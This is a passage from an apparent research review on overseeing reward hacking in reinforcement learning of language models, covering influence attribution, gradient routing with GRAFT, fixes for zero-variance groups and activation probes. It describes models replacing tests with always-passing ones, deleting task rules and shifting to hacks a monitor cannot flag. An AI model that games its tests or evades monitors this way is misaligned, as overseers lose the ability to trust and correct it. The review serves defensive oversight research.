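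Simple sums also leave out the effect of early rollouts on later data. *RL-IF* includes this effect by estimating how the final policy would differ if one sample were missing, including changes in what the policy would sample afterwards. On LunarLander, some samples that looked harmful within one round proved beneficial over several, so a within-round score can have the wrong sign even when it is far from zero.

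*RL-IF* tested its estimates by removing sets of samples and retraining over two consecutive rounds on two simulated robots. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, so even the better estimates explained little of the actual effects. Leaving the effect on later sampling out of the estimates hardly changed the correlations. But two rounds may be too few for that effect to build up, and it could plausibly matter when a hack generates its own training data over hundreds of rounds.

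*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested an influence estimate summed over checkpoints on a behaviour with a known cause. After a short supervised warm-up, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a random half of the rollouts earned a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference.

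Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts with each attribution method and measured the share of top-ranked rollouts that had been boosted. Over three runs, the sum over checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.41, where chance was about 0.09. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no target behaviour, scored between 0.39 and 0.42. The bonus created differences in reward, and groups without them contributed no gradient. Large gradients therefore indicated steps where rewards differed within many groups. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method performed close to chance.

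This result shows that an apparently successful attribution may only have found when the model was learning. It doesn't show that summing fails for individual rollouts, because the experiment stored one gradient per step. All rollouts in a step therefore had identical scores, and no method could have separated them.

In the same experiment, a baseline that considered only a late window of rollouts scored a misleading 0.000 in all three runs, because none of the boosted rollouts were in that window. This result follows from the design, but an overseer who saved only recent data would miss influential earlier rollouts in the same way.

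Nautiyal also computed separate gradients for new rollouts sampled at step 100, when 82% to 93% of responses contained the planted word. The average log-probability of a response's tokens predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method, because the behaviour was so common that responses without it were unlikely. After correcting for this, the gradient's direction separated the two kinds of response in two runs but not in the third. In one of those two runs, the separation fell to near chance when Nautiyal sampled new responses from the same checkpoint.

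Gradients from the planted word alone gave a more consistent result. Their cosine similarity to a target built from the same word in real responses was between 0.11 and 0.30 in all three runs. Over a whole response, gradients from the other tokens masked this direction. An overseer might therefore do better by tracing the few tokens that carry out a hack, if the hack has such tokens and the overseer can find them.

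## Gradient routing when advantages vanish

Gradient fingerprints and influence estimates use gradients as evidence, whereas gradient routing uses them to put an unwanted behaviour in parameters that developers can later delete. The worry is that late in training there will be no gradient left to route.

### From masks to absorption

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 as a change to backpropagation, the calculation that carries the loss backwards through a network. They multiply the gradient along chosen connections by a weight that depends on the training example, but predictions still use the whole network. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection.

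To remove a capability, gradient routing adds new neurons, steers updates from the unwanted data towards them during training, and then deletes them. In one test, a model with 28 million parameters was trained on children's stories, and those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland were treated as unwanted. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, routing removed more of what the model had learned about them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but the model performed worse on the other stories.

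Filtering fails in this case because the model still learns from the unlabelled stories. To explain why routing does better, Cloud and colleagues proposed *absorption*, which has three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for related data too.
2. Those features help the network predict related examples that nobody labelled, so its errors on them shrink.
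3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features.

Absorption therefore depends on gradients shrinking, since the deletable region has to learn the behaviour first and leave little for other parameters to learn.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and routed the labelled Spanish text to a small set of parameters. In a 64-million-parameter model, unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated those same parameters, even without a mask. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the remaining parameters learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size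 alone doesn't explain the result.

In that experiment, the model learned to predict a fixed text, and no advantage multiplied the gradient. The same is true of Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, a more recent application of routing to pretraining. Anthropic developed this method so that a single training run could approximate several models trained on differently filtered data.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The overseer could see which one the agent had reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, the update went to one of two expert modules, and in the others it went to the whole network. With 5% oversight, the diamond expert alone performed about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. However, a later reproduction found that an ordinary policy nearly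 matched routing if training stopped early enough.

### How GRAFT trains two adapters

GRAFT, the version that Ward and colleagues built for language models, freezes the original model and adds two equal-sized sets of neurons to each layer. One set, the *retain adapter*, is meant to learn the intended task, and the other, the *forget adapter*, is meant to learn the hacks. Each training step works as follows.

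1. With both adapters switched on, the policy produces a group of rollouts for each prompt.
2. A monitor flags some of the rollouts as hacks.
3. GRAFT calculates advantages from the original rewards, using the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts as the baseline. It still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.
4. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
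5. The policy also trains in an *anchor* environment with the forget adapter switched off, which updates only the retain adapter. Ideally, this environment has no loophole.

After training, developers delete the forget adapter.

The monitor reads text, so it can flag a hack equally well when every advantage is zero. The intervention can fade, though, because it acts through the gradient. The flags don't change the reward, so the policy doesn't get more reward by hiding its hacks from the monitor.

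The changed baseline compensates for a side effect of masking. Flagged hacks tend to earn more reward than other rollouts, so under the usual baseline the unflagged rollouts would have a negative average advantage. The retain adapter would then learn mostly what to avoid, and Ward and colleagues found that this made its performance less stable. With the new baseline, the advantages of the unflagged rollouts in a group sum to zero.

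The type of adapter also matters. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters, a common type that adds a small correction to an existing weight matrix, separated behaviours less well. In the limiting case they use to explain this, two adapters each add an unrestricted correction to the same matrix. Any unflagged rollout then produces the same gradient for both, so they learn the same things from it. Separate sets of neurons don't have this problem.

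### Why Adam would undo the routing

Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so doubling every gradient to the forget adapter would not change the size of that adapter's steps. Masking would shrink the retain adapter's gradients, but Adam would scale them back up.

GRAFT prevents this by estimating gradient size from the gradients that would occur without routing. It still takes the direction and strength of the step from the routed gradients. Suppose that flagged and unflagged rollouts each contribute a steady gradient of 1 to one parameter in each adapter. Without routing, both parameters would have a gradient of 2. With routing, the retain parameter's gradient is 1 and the forget parameter's is 1 + 2 = 3. Ordinary Adam would divide 1 by 1 and 3 by 3, so both parameters would move at the same speed. GRAFT divides both gradients by 2, so the retain parameter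 moves at half speed and the forget parameter at 1.5 times full speed.

The doubling is meant to keep the sum of the two speeds at 2, as it would be with no routing. Without the doubling, the policy would learn flagged behaviours more slowly than others, and the monitor would in effect become part of the reward.

The correction preserves the balance between the adapters, but if every advantage is zero, GRAFT has nothing to rescale.

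### Hack rates with and without routing

Ward and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen3-8B in the number-puzzle environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). After a short supervised warm-up, the model hacked 4.7% of the time. It could hack by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others. Training ran for 200 steps with groups of 16 rollouts, and LeetCode programming problems were the anchor.

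The model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to replace the test in most rollouts. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacks. Two methods encourage hacking during training, one through the prompt and the other through the model's activations, and then withdraw the encouragement. Both reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

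With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut the rate of all hacks to 1.6%, below the starting rate. Training both adapters on every rollout and then deleting one left a hack rate of about 22%, so routing accounted for most of the improvement. Ward and colleagues report that the solve rate on prompts without the loophole rose about 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their table of task performance shows a somewhat larger gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%.

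GRAFT's lead was smaller in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacks, and the method that requested hacks in the prompt matched GRAFT on both hack rate and solve rate.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions about household objects and on some questions earns extra reward for using the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor misses "indeed". Penalising or filtering flagged rollouts led to high rates of undetectable hacks across the environments. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates of the methods tested, but it often did worse than the reward penalty on the intended task. Its anchor updates also used the monitor to penalise hacks that the retain adapter produced on its own, so the monitor influenced some rewards.

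The third experiment used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. Half of the training examples were coding sessions that contained hacks, and a fifth of those were labeled. Researchers then gave the models 99 new tasks with a prompt that explicitly asked them to cheat. The GRAFT model never hacked, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time and the version without routing 80%. Each method had only one training run, and the differences were much less clear without the cheating prompt. Supervised training doesn't use advantages, so this result supports routing but is little evidence of how it behaves when reinforcement learning converges.

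### When rewards become equal

If all eight rollouts on a prompt earn the same reward, neither adapter gets a reward gradient from that group. In the earlier group of five hacks and three honest solutions, even a perfect monitor would make no difference, because a zero gradient is still zero after it is masked or doubled.

When rewards do vary, GRAFT's changed baseline gives the following advantages, assuming that the monitor flags every hack.

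| Group of eight | Each flagged hack | Each honest solution | Each failure | Adapters with a reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hacks, 2 honest solutions, 1 failure | +1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | Both |
| 7 hacks, 1 failure | +3.0 | – | 0 | Forget only |
| 7 hacks, 1 honest solution | 0 | 0 | – | Neither |

In the group of seven hacks and one failure, the failure is the only unflagged rollout, so its own reward is the baseline and its advantage is zero. Each hack's advantage is 1 divided by the standard deviation of 0.33, or about 3. Under standard GRPO, each hack's advantage would be +0.38 and the failure's would be −2.65.

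The new baseline raises a hack's advantage from 0.38 to 3 but leaves the expected update the same size before doubling. If the policy hacks with probability 7/8 and otherwise fails, the average trajectory score of the hacks is a seventh as long as that of the failures and points in the opposite direction. Using these averages, seven hacks with a weight of 3 give the same total as seven hacks at 0.38 and one failure at −2.65. With the new baseline, the whole update comes from flagged hacks rather than partly from failures, so none of it reaches the retain adapter.

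The retain adapter can therefore lose its signal before the forget adapter does. It needs at least two unflagged rollouts with different rewards, while the forget adapter needs only a difference somewhere in the group. Let c be the probability of an honest solution, n that of a failure and h that of a flagged hack. The chance that a group of G rollouts gives the retain adapter a reward gradient is

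1 − (1 − c)^G − (1 − n)^G + h^G

In one of Moya and colleagues' GRPO experiments, 2.2% of final responses were correct, 0.6% failed the check and the rest were hacks. If a monitor had flagged every hack and every prompt had these rates, about 5% of groups of eight would have updated the forget adapter, but only 0.7% would have updated the retain adapter.

Two other sources of gradient can remain. The retain adapter still learns from anchor prompts, as long as rewards vary there. Training in the toy environments, but not in the Qwen3-8B runs, also included a KL penalty. GRAFT routes the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so a flagged hack in a zero-variance group still moves the forget adapter back towards the original model.

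Ward and colleagues describe one case in which the policy came to produce only hacks. The task was to sort a list, and some prompts also rewarded copying it unsorted. Prompts without the loophole originally included an instruction about the output format. When the researchers replaced that cue with a much subtler one, the model copied the list on every kind of prompt. No rollout contained a sorted list, so training had no correct behaviour to reinforce. Penalising flagged hacks worked slightly better, because it made the policy try something else.

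The main experiment did not test this extreme. With both adapters on, the 8-billion-parameter model replaced the test in at most 38% of rollouts, so the retain adapter could still learn from many others.

### Hacks that are already in the forget adapter

A defender of routing can reply that a missing gradient late in training does no harm. By then, the forget adapter contains the hack, so deleting that adapter will remove it. Without a reward gradient, the retain adapter isn't learning the hack either. Routing needs a signal only while the policy is learning, whereas an overseer who reads gradients needs one when inspecting the policy.

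This is a good reply when the monitor has flagged enough of the hacks that matter. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, hacking had moved entirely into the forget adapter by the end of training. Deleting the adapter also removed related behaviour that had never appeared in training. On LeetCode problems with editable tests, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters and 9.9% without the forget adapter, close to the original model's 11.5%. With both adapters, it hacked mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, which wasn't possible in Countdown-Code.

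A plateau in reward doesn't guarantee that the separation is complete. In some of the toy environments, the hack rate after deleting the forget adapter fell only once the reward had levelled off, so stopping training at the plateau would have left a model that still hacked. The retain adapter was still changing at that stage, plausibly because of the anchor updates, which penalised flagged hacks while the forget adapter was off. When Ward and colleagues removed the anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the toy environments. Removing them made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but the researchers suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary there too.

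### Late and unflagged hacks

Reward hacks appear at different points in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and noted the step at which at least half of the rollouts first became hacks. That step varied widely between training set-ups and between repeated runs of the same set-up, and a higher initial hack rate didn't necessarily make it earlier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that timing also depended on the type of hack: models tended to exploit a grader's biases about tone and wording early, and learned to praise their own answers later.

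Even late in training, though, the policy can learn a new hack from reward only if rewards differ within some group, and GRAFT can route the resulting gradient. But if the monitor doesn't recognise the hack, both adapters will learn it.

Once rewards become equal, that mistake is hard to correct. Suppose developers improve the monitor at step 1,000 so that it begins to flag a hack the retain adapter learned at step 300. In zero-variance groups, the new flags have no effect. Even in mixed groups, routing a successful hack to the forget adapter strengthens it there without weakening it in the retain adapter. Developers would have to penalise the hack with the forget adapter switched off, or restart from an earlier checkpoint.

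Some hacks also change form during training, so a monitor tuned to an early version could miss a later one. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy*, the policies first rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. After about 10 steps they turned to honest attempts, and from about step 25 they hacked successfully by replacing the checks with print statements.

The failed first version could also cause a problem for routing. A flagged hack that earns less than the unflagged rollouts has a negative advantage, so the forget adapter would learn to avoid hacking. If training ended during the honest phase, deleting that adapter would remove this learned avoidance, and the failed hacks could return. This follows from GRAFT's update rule, but Ward and colleagues didn't test it. In their experiments, flagged rollouts tended to earn more than unflagged ones.

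Routing can work even when the monitor misses many hacks. In the toy environments, Ward and colleagues lowered the chance of flagging each detectable hack to as little as 10%, and GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially. But when they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. Roughly four fifths of the hacks in that task were detectable before training, so after the swap the monitor could have caught only about a fifth. This low share can't fully explain the failure, because a similar share was detectable at the start of the household-object task, where GRAFT worked. The hacks the policy learns during training probably matter more than its initial mix.

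### Why unflagged hacks sometimes disappear

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why GRAFT might suppress hacks that the monitor never flags:

- *Preempted exploration*: if the policy already earns high reward from flagged hacks, an unflagged hack has little or no advantage, so training doesn't reinforce it.
- *Inoculation*: if the forget adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, its trajectory score is short and it changes the retain adapter less.
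- *Absorption*: if the forget adapter contains features useful for hacking, a larger share of the update strengthens those features, and the retain adapter learns less.

Preempted exploration and inoculation rely on the same shrinkage that weakens gradient-based detectors. The advantage shrinks in preempted exploration, and the trajectory score shrinks in inoculation. A fading signal can therefore help routing, provided the forget adapter learns to hack first.

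Preempted exploration fits the Countdown-Code results, in which the undetectable hacks never took hold. It can't explain the supervised experiment, where the training data were fixed, or the toy environments where the policy kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. One of the other two mechanisms, or something else, must have contributed in those cases.

The evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak. In exploratory toy experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradient norms between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had reported in supervised training. GRAFT did outperform a method that first trains a forget adapter on labelled hacks and then freezes it. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show that absorption is.

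A small forum experiment from 2026, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, tested whether absorption could work without labelled rollouts. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LeetCode problems where the policy could overwrite the grader's test function. The experimenter first looked for a direction in the model's activations or gradients to serve as the monitor, but none sorted the rollouts precisely enough. He then used pairs of hacking and clean solutions to initialise two adapters, one pointing towards hacking and the other away from it, and updated both on every rollout.

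With both adapters active, the policy hacked in 52.9% of held-out tests. Resetting the hack adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, a fall of 63%. That is a large reduction for a method with no monitor, but the choice of direction may not explain most of it. A control run with the two starting directions reversed ended with a hack rate of 22%, and because each evaluation used only 32 prompts, the 2.5-point difference could easily be noise. The runs also lasted only 30 steps, too short to show whether the separation would survive convergence. Both adapters were LoRA adapters, which Ward and colleagues found less effective at keeping behaviours apart.

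## Sampling and advantage fixes for group-relative methods

Zero-variance groups waste computation and weaken oversight, and developers have proposed many fixes. Some replace or avoid these groups, while others give their rollouts a nonzero advantage. All of them aim to make learning faster or better, and several would leave an overseer with less to inspect.

### Dynamic sampling

The best-known fix is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*. The system samples 16 responses to each prompt and throws away any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

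Dynamic sampling, the last of five changes the developers added to GRPO, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%. They added the changes one after another, so the gain may depend on the other four. The model also reached the same accuracy sooner than without it. The extra sampling had little effect on total training time, because the model needed fewer updates and the system had to wait for the longest responses anyway.

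Dynamic sampling did less well in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's maths problems. For the same 1,056 updates, it needed 5.3 times as many rollouts as GRPO but averaged 49.6% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. When limited to about 1.5 times GRPO's rollouts, it completed only 32 updates and averaged 35.1%. The policy initially solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, so the system discarded nearly everything it generated. On a smaller model with easier problems, dynamic sampling raised the average from 31.1% to 32.9% with 2.45 times the rollouts.

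Comparisons that count only updates leave out the extra sampling that dynamic sampling requires. Xu and Ding (2025) point out in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that "steps" in reports on dynamic sampling usually means learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps can be about five times higher.

Xu and Ding also derive how many rollouts it takes to see both outcomes on one prompt with success rate p. If the first rollout passes, the system needs an average of 1/(1 − p) more to see a failure. If the first one fails, it needs 1/p more to see a pass. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

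E[N] = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

The formula assumes that the system keeps sampling the same prompt, but DAPO moves on to a new one after each discarded group, so a prompt that the policy always passes wastes only one group each time it comes up. If a share Z of groups has zero variance, DAPO must generate 1/(1 − Z) groups for each one it keeps. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, Z rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. At those rates, DAPO would generate about 2.5 groups for each one kept at first and more than 5 later.

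### Avoiding zero-variance groups

In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), Shopee's LLM team objects that discarding rollouts wastes too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team removed prompts that smaller models consistently solved, then sampled more rollouts per prompt, which cut the zero-variance rate by 17%. It also penalized long or repetitive answers, so rewards can differ even when every answer is correct. About 5% of groups still had zero variance.

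Larger groups don't help with prompts that the policy always passes or always fails. Another option is to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this for prompts that have stopped giving a signal.

Some methods try to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups. *LEEPS* (2026) chooses prompts before generating any rollouts. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts, then compares every prompt's pass rate before and after this training. Its score favours prompts that move away from constant failure but don't reach constant success. For groups of eight, a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.412, while one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001.

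This method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on maths problems from 37.7% to 39.5%. Dynamic sampling reached 38.5%, and the two together reached 40.1%. Scoring the prompts took 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

The method does not distinguish a prompt on which hacking spreads quickly from one that the policy is mastering honestly, so it would sample the hacked prompt less often. This is a drawback for an overseer, though every prompt keeps at least a quarter of its original chance of selection.

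### Baselines from outside the group

Xu and Ding's method, SPO, samples one response per prompt instead of a group. It subtracts from the reward a running estimate of the prompt's success rate, kept across batches. The estimate gives more weight to recent results, and its memory ranges from about 8 to 25 results, shorter when the policy is changing quickly. SPO then rescales the resulting advantages across the whole batch.

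With this baseline, advantages fade gradually as the estimate catches up with the policy. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 when the policy begins to pass a prompt every time. With the shortest memory, the advantage of a pass, before rescaling, falls from 0.5 to 0.035 after 20 consecutive passes.

On five maths competitions with Qwen3-8B, SPO raised majority-vote accuracy over 32 attempts from 60.4% to 63.8%. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose only from 55.7% to 56.0%. SPO also samples uncertain prompts more often. A prompt with an estimated success rate of 0.5 is 11 times as likely to be sampled as one with an estimate of 1.

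*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the groups but adds a comparison between prompts. It takes each prompt's mean reward, subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the "global" advantage of every response to that prompt. COPO blends this with the usual GRPO advantage, giving the global one more weight when the group's final answers agree. If every prompt in the batch has the same mean reward, the global advantages are also zero and the problem returns.

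With a 3-billion-parameter model, COPO's best score on MATH-500 after about 60 training steps was 60.4%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. On AIME 2024 it did slightly worse, at 6.7% against 7.1%. Using global advantages only for groups in which every answer was wrong gave 58.9% on MATH-500, so about two thirds of the gain was possible without any signal from groups in which every answer was correct.

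Han and colleagues acknowledge that the global advantage can give poor responses too much credit, because it is the same for the whole group. The same limitation applies to hacks. In the earlier group of five hacks and three honest solutions, all eight rollouts pass. If the batch average is lower, all eight get the same positive advantage, say +1. Their advantage-weighted gradients are no longer zero, so a detector can compare them again, but the advantage does not indicate which rollouts are hacks.

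The group's update also doesn't make honest solutions more likely. If a single token decides whether a rollout hacks, and the probability of hacking is 5/8, each hack pushes towards hacking with strength 3/8 and each honest solution pushes away from it with strength 5/8. The pushes from the group's five hacks and three honest solutions therefore cancel exactly. Other groups will by chance contain more or fewer than five hacks, so their updates would make the hack rate drift at random.

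A constant advantage could be more useful for gradient routing, though this combination is only a proposal. If a monitor flagged the five hacks, the hacks would update only the forget adapter, while the three honest solutions would update both adapters. The retain adapter would then learn to avoid the hack, even though all the rewards were equal. GRAFT's baseline would have to be removed for this to work, because it makes all eight advantages zero.

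### Rewarding groups that all pass

Le and colleagues assign advantages to zero-variance groups directly. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats mixed groups as GRPO does. When every answer is correct, each token gets an advantage of

αH

where H is the entropy of the policy's distribution at that position and α sets the scale. When every answer is wrong, the advantage is

−α(H_max − H)

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response. The method therefore gives the largest rewards and the smallest penalties to tokens where the policy was uncertain, which are often the points where the reasoning could branch.

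RL-ZVP used the same number of rollouts as GRPO and raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% on the 1.7B model and from 49.9% to 55.1% on the 8B model. Shopee's team used RL-ZVP for the 5% of groups that still had zero variance.

RL-ZVP could be harmful when the reward has a loophole. If all eight responses in a group successfully exploit it, RL-ZVP makes those responses more likely, whereas GRPO wouldn't reinforce them. This follows from the formula, but Le and colleagues tested the method only on maths problems and didn't look for hacks.

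The new signal also fades as the policy becomes more deterministic. When the probability of hacking at a deciding token rises from 5/8 to 99%, the entropy there falls from 0.66 to 0.056. The token's score shrinks too, so the hack's advantage-weighted gradient at that token becomes more than 400 times smaller.

### The weight of a rare outcome

Dynamic sampling keeps groups where nearly all rollouts have the same outcome, and GRPO gives the rare outcome in these groups extra weight. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues put the advantage of a single success among 16 rollouts at about 3.87. On a four-option question, random guessing would average four successes in 16, so a single success is weak evidence of reasoning. Guessing can also work on questions that aren't multiple-choice, since about 56% of the problems in a version of MATH have short answers from a limited range.

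Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every pass the same advantage c. Each failure gets −c times the number of passes divided by the number of failures, so the advantages sum to zero. On eight maths benchmarks, SignBalance raised the average accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 34.2% to 36.6%.

SignBalance removes the extra weight from rare successes, which would include a hack's first success, but it increases the weight of rare failures. If the counts are per group, as in the formula, one failure among 15 passes has an advantage of −15c, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. Late in training, failures would then displace hacks from the largest gradients even more than they do under GRPO.

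*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline, instead of the mean, to keep the emphasis on rare successes. When rewards are pass or fail, this baseline is either 0 or 1. It is 0 on hard prompts, where only successes have a nonzero advantage, and 1 on easy prompts, where only failures do. Once a policy hacks a prompt often enough to raise the baseline to 1, every successful hack has an advantage of exactly zero, even if other attempts in the group fail.

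### Pruning and smaller rollout budgets

*Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents FastRL, a method meant to save computation on rollouts that teach the model the same thing. FastRL compares rollouts with the same advantage and removes those whose text is too similar to one it has already kept. By default, two rollouts are too similar if they share more than a fifth of their short token sequences. When pruning removes many rollouts, FastRL also generates fewer per prompt in the next epoch, down to a minimum of two.

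On a set of geometry problems, FastRL cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from 29.7 to 13.9 hours, and average accuracy on other benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 52.6%. Most of the speedup came from pruning, which alone made training 2.06 times as fast as GRPO. Smaller budgets alone made it 1.15 times as fast, and the two together made it 2.14 times as fast.

Neither part restores vanished advantages, and smaller groups make the problem worse. At a success rate of 0.9, 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, but only 18% of groups of two do. Pruning could also remove evidence of implicit hacking, since FastRL might keep an honest solution and discard an implicit hack that reads like it. Yang and colleagues justify pruning by showing that similar texts usually produce similar gradients, but implicit hacks could be an exception.

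### The blind spot in filtered batches

If the policy successfully hacks the reward on a prompt every time, dynamic sampling excludes that prompt from the training batch, so a detector that uses only the batch misses those hacks.

For any single prompt, filtering doesn't change the proportion of hacks among passing rollouts, because the filter depends only on rewards. The distortion comes from differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts contain a loophole, and the policy passes these only by hacking. The other half have no loophole, and the policy solves them honestly 50% of the time. For groups of eight, the formula for mixed groups gives the following hack rates.

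| Success rate of hacking on loophole prompts | Hack rate among all rollouts | Hack rate after dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 40% | 35% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 22% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

As the policy gets better at hacking, the hack rate in the filtered batch first rises and then falls to zero. An overseer who watched only that batch might conclude that training had stopped the hacking. These figures are calculated from DAPO's filtering rule and invented success rates, not measured in a training run.

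Methods that choose prompts in advance can create a similar blind spot, but they leave no discarded rollouts to check.

Some filters can keep groups in which every answer is correct. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once, to be both accurate and fast. Its filter keeps a group if the rollouts differ enough in speed and at least one is correct, so a group of only successful hacks could stay in the batch. But the differences in advantage would come from speed, so training would favour a fast hack over a slower honest solution.

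Filtering can also prevent some reward hacking. Hu and colleagues warn that when every answer in a group is wrong, speed alone determines the advantages, which often leads to hacking, so their filter removes those groups. Han and colleagues similarly warn that a model earning separate rewards for formatting and correctness may learn the format quickly and neglect the reasoning.

### Changes to the detector

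Developers can keep dynamic sampling for training and still send the discarded groups to the detector. The system has already generated these rollouts, so the only extra work is storing and scoring them. In the 1.7-billion-parameter maths run by Ellison and colleagues, 53% of the groups generated under dynamic sampling had zero variance, so scoring every group would roughly double the detector's work.

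Scoring a random sample of the discarded rollouts would take less compute than scoring them all. If 5% of them were hacks, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the detector could still miss it. The overseer should sample all-passed groups separately, because all-failed groups contain no rewarded hacks and could make up most of the discards. Scoring discarded groups this way is an untested proposal.

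A detector that uses advantage-weighted gradients would still get only zeros from these groups. Setting every advantage to one avoids this. GRIFT in effect does this, since it uses the likelihood gradient. It could still separate hacks from honest code when the hack rate was 81%, but it could not separate hacks from honest answers on maths when the rate was 92%.

The overseer would need to score each rollout individually, because trajectory scores tend to cancel when summed over a group. Setting the advantage to one would also change what an influence estimate measures. The estimate would reflect what a policy would learn if trained to imitate the rollout, rather than what the rollout taught during reinforcement learning.

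If nearly every rollout is a hack, the detector also needs honest ones for comparison. An overseer could add prompts on which hacking isn't yet universal, but mixed rewards aren't enough to identify them, since a prompt's rollouts might all be either hacks or failures. Gradients also differ a lot between prompts, as *BPPO* found, so a clustering method might group rollouts by prompt instead of by behaviour.

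Honest solutions to the same prompt would avoid that confusion. The overseer could save them from an earlier checkpoint and recompute their gradients with the current policy, as Gradient-Aligned Reward does with expert solutions.

The overseer could also sample extra rollouts at a higher temperature and use them only for detection, not training. If the policy hacks 99% of the time at a single deciding token, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the share of honest choices from 1% to about 9%, which would give the detector more honest rollouts to compare with the hacks. However, a higher temperature also makes every other token more random, so some of the extra rollouts may be incoherent, and the detector could end up separating coherent from incoherent text. Both ways of adding honest rollouts are only proposals.

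## Activation-based monitors compared with gradient-based ones

An overseer can also score rollouts without computing gradients, by using the policy's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and the overseer chooses w and b in advance. Some monitors use a *concept direction* as w. This is the average difference in activations between texts that express a concept and closely matched texts that don't.

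### No advantage and no prediction error

Activations depend on the parameters, the prompt and the response, but not on the reward, the baseline or the other rollouts in the group. In the earlier group of five hacks and three honest solutions, where every advantage is zero, a probe still scores all eight responses. Premise 2 is therefore false for probes, as it is for GRIFT's likelihood gradients.

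Probes also receive as strong an input from a confident policy as from an uncertain one, whereas likelihood gradients shrink as the policy grows confident. In the output layer, a token's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the activations entering the layer, so it shrinks as the error does. The activations needn't shrink, because most current language models rescale them to a standard size before the output layer.

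The probe has to read activations from tokens after the point where hacks and honest solutions diverge. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical for every rollout on that prompt. At most, a probe could use them to detect that the prompt tends to elicit hacking.

### The shortcut direction

*From Rebound to Remedy* tracked a concept direction for shortcut-taking during reinforcement learning. The direction came from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, the speaker in one sentence closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, while the speaker in the other fixes the underlying problem. The direction ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

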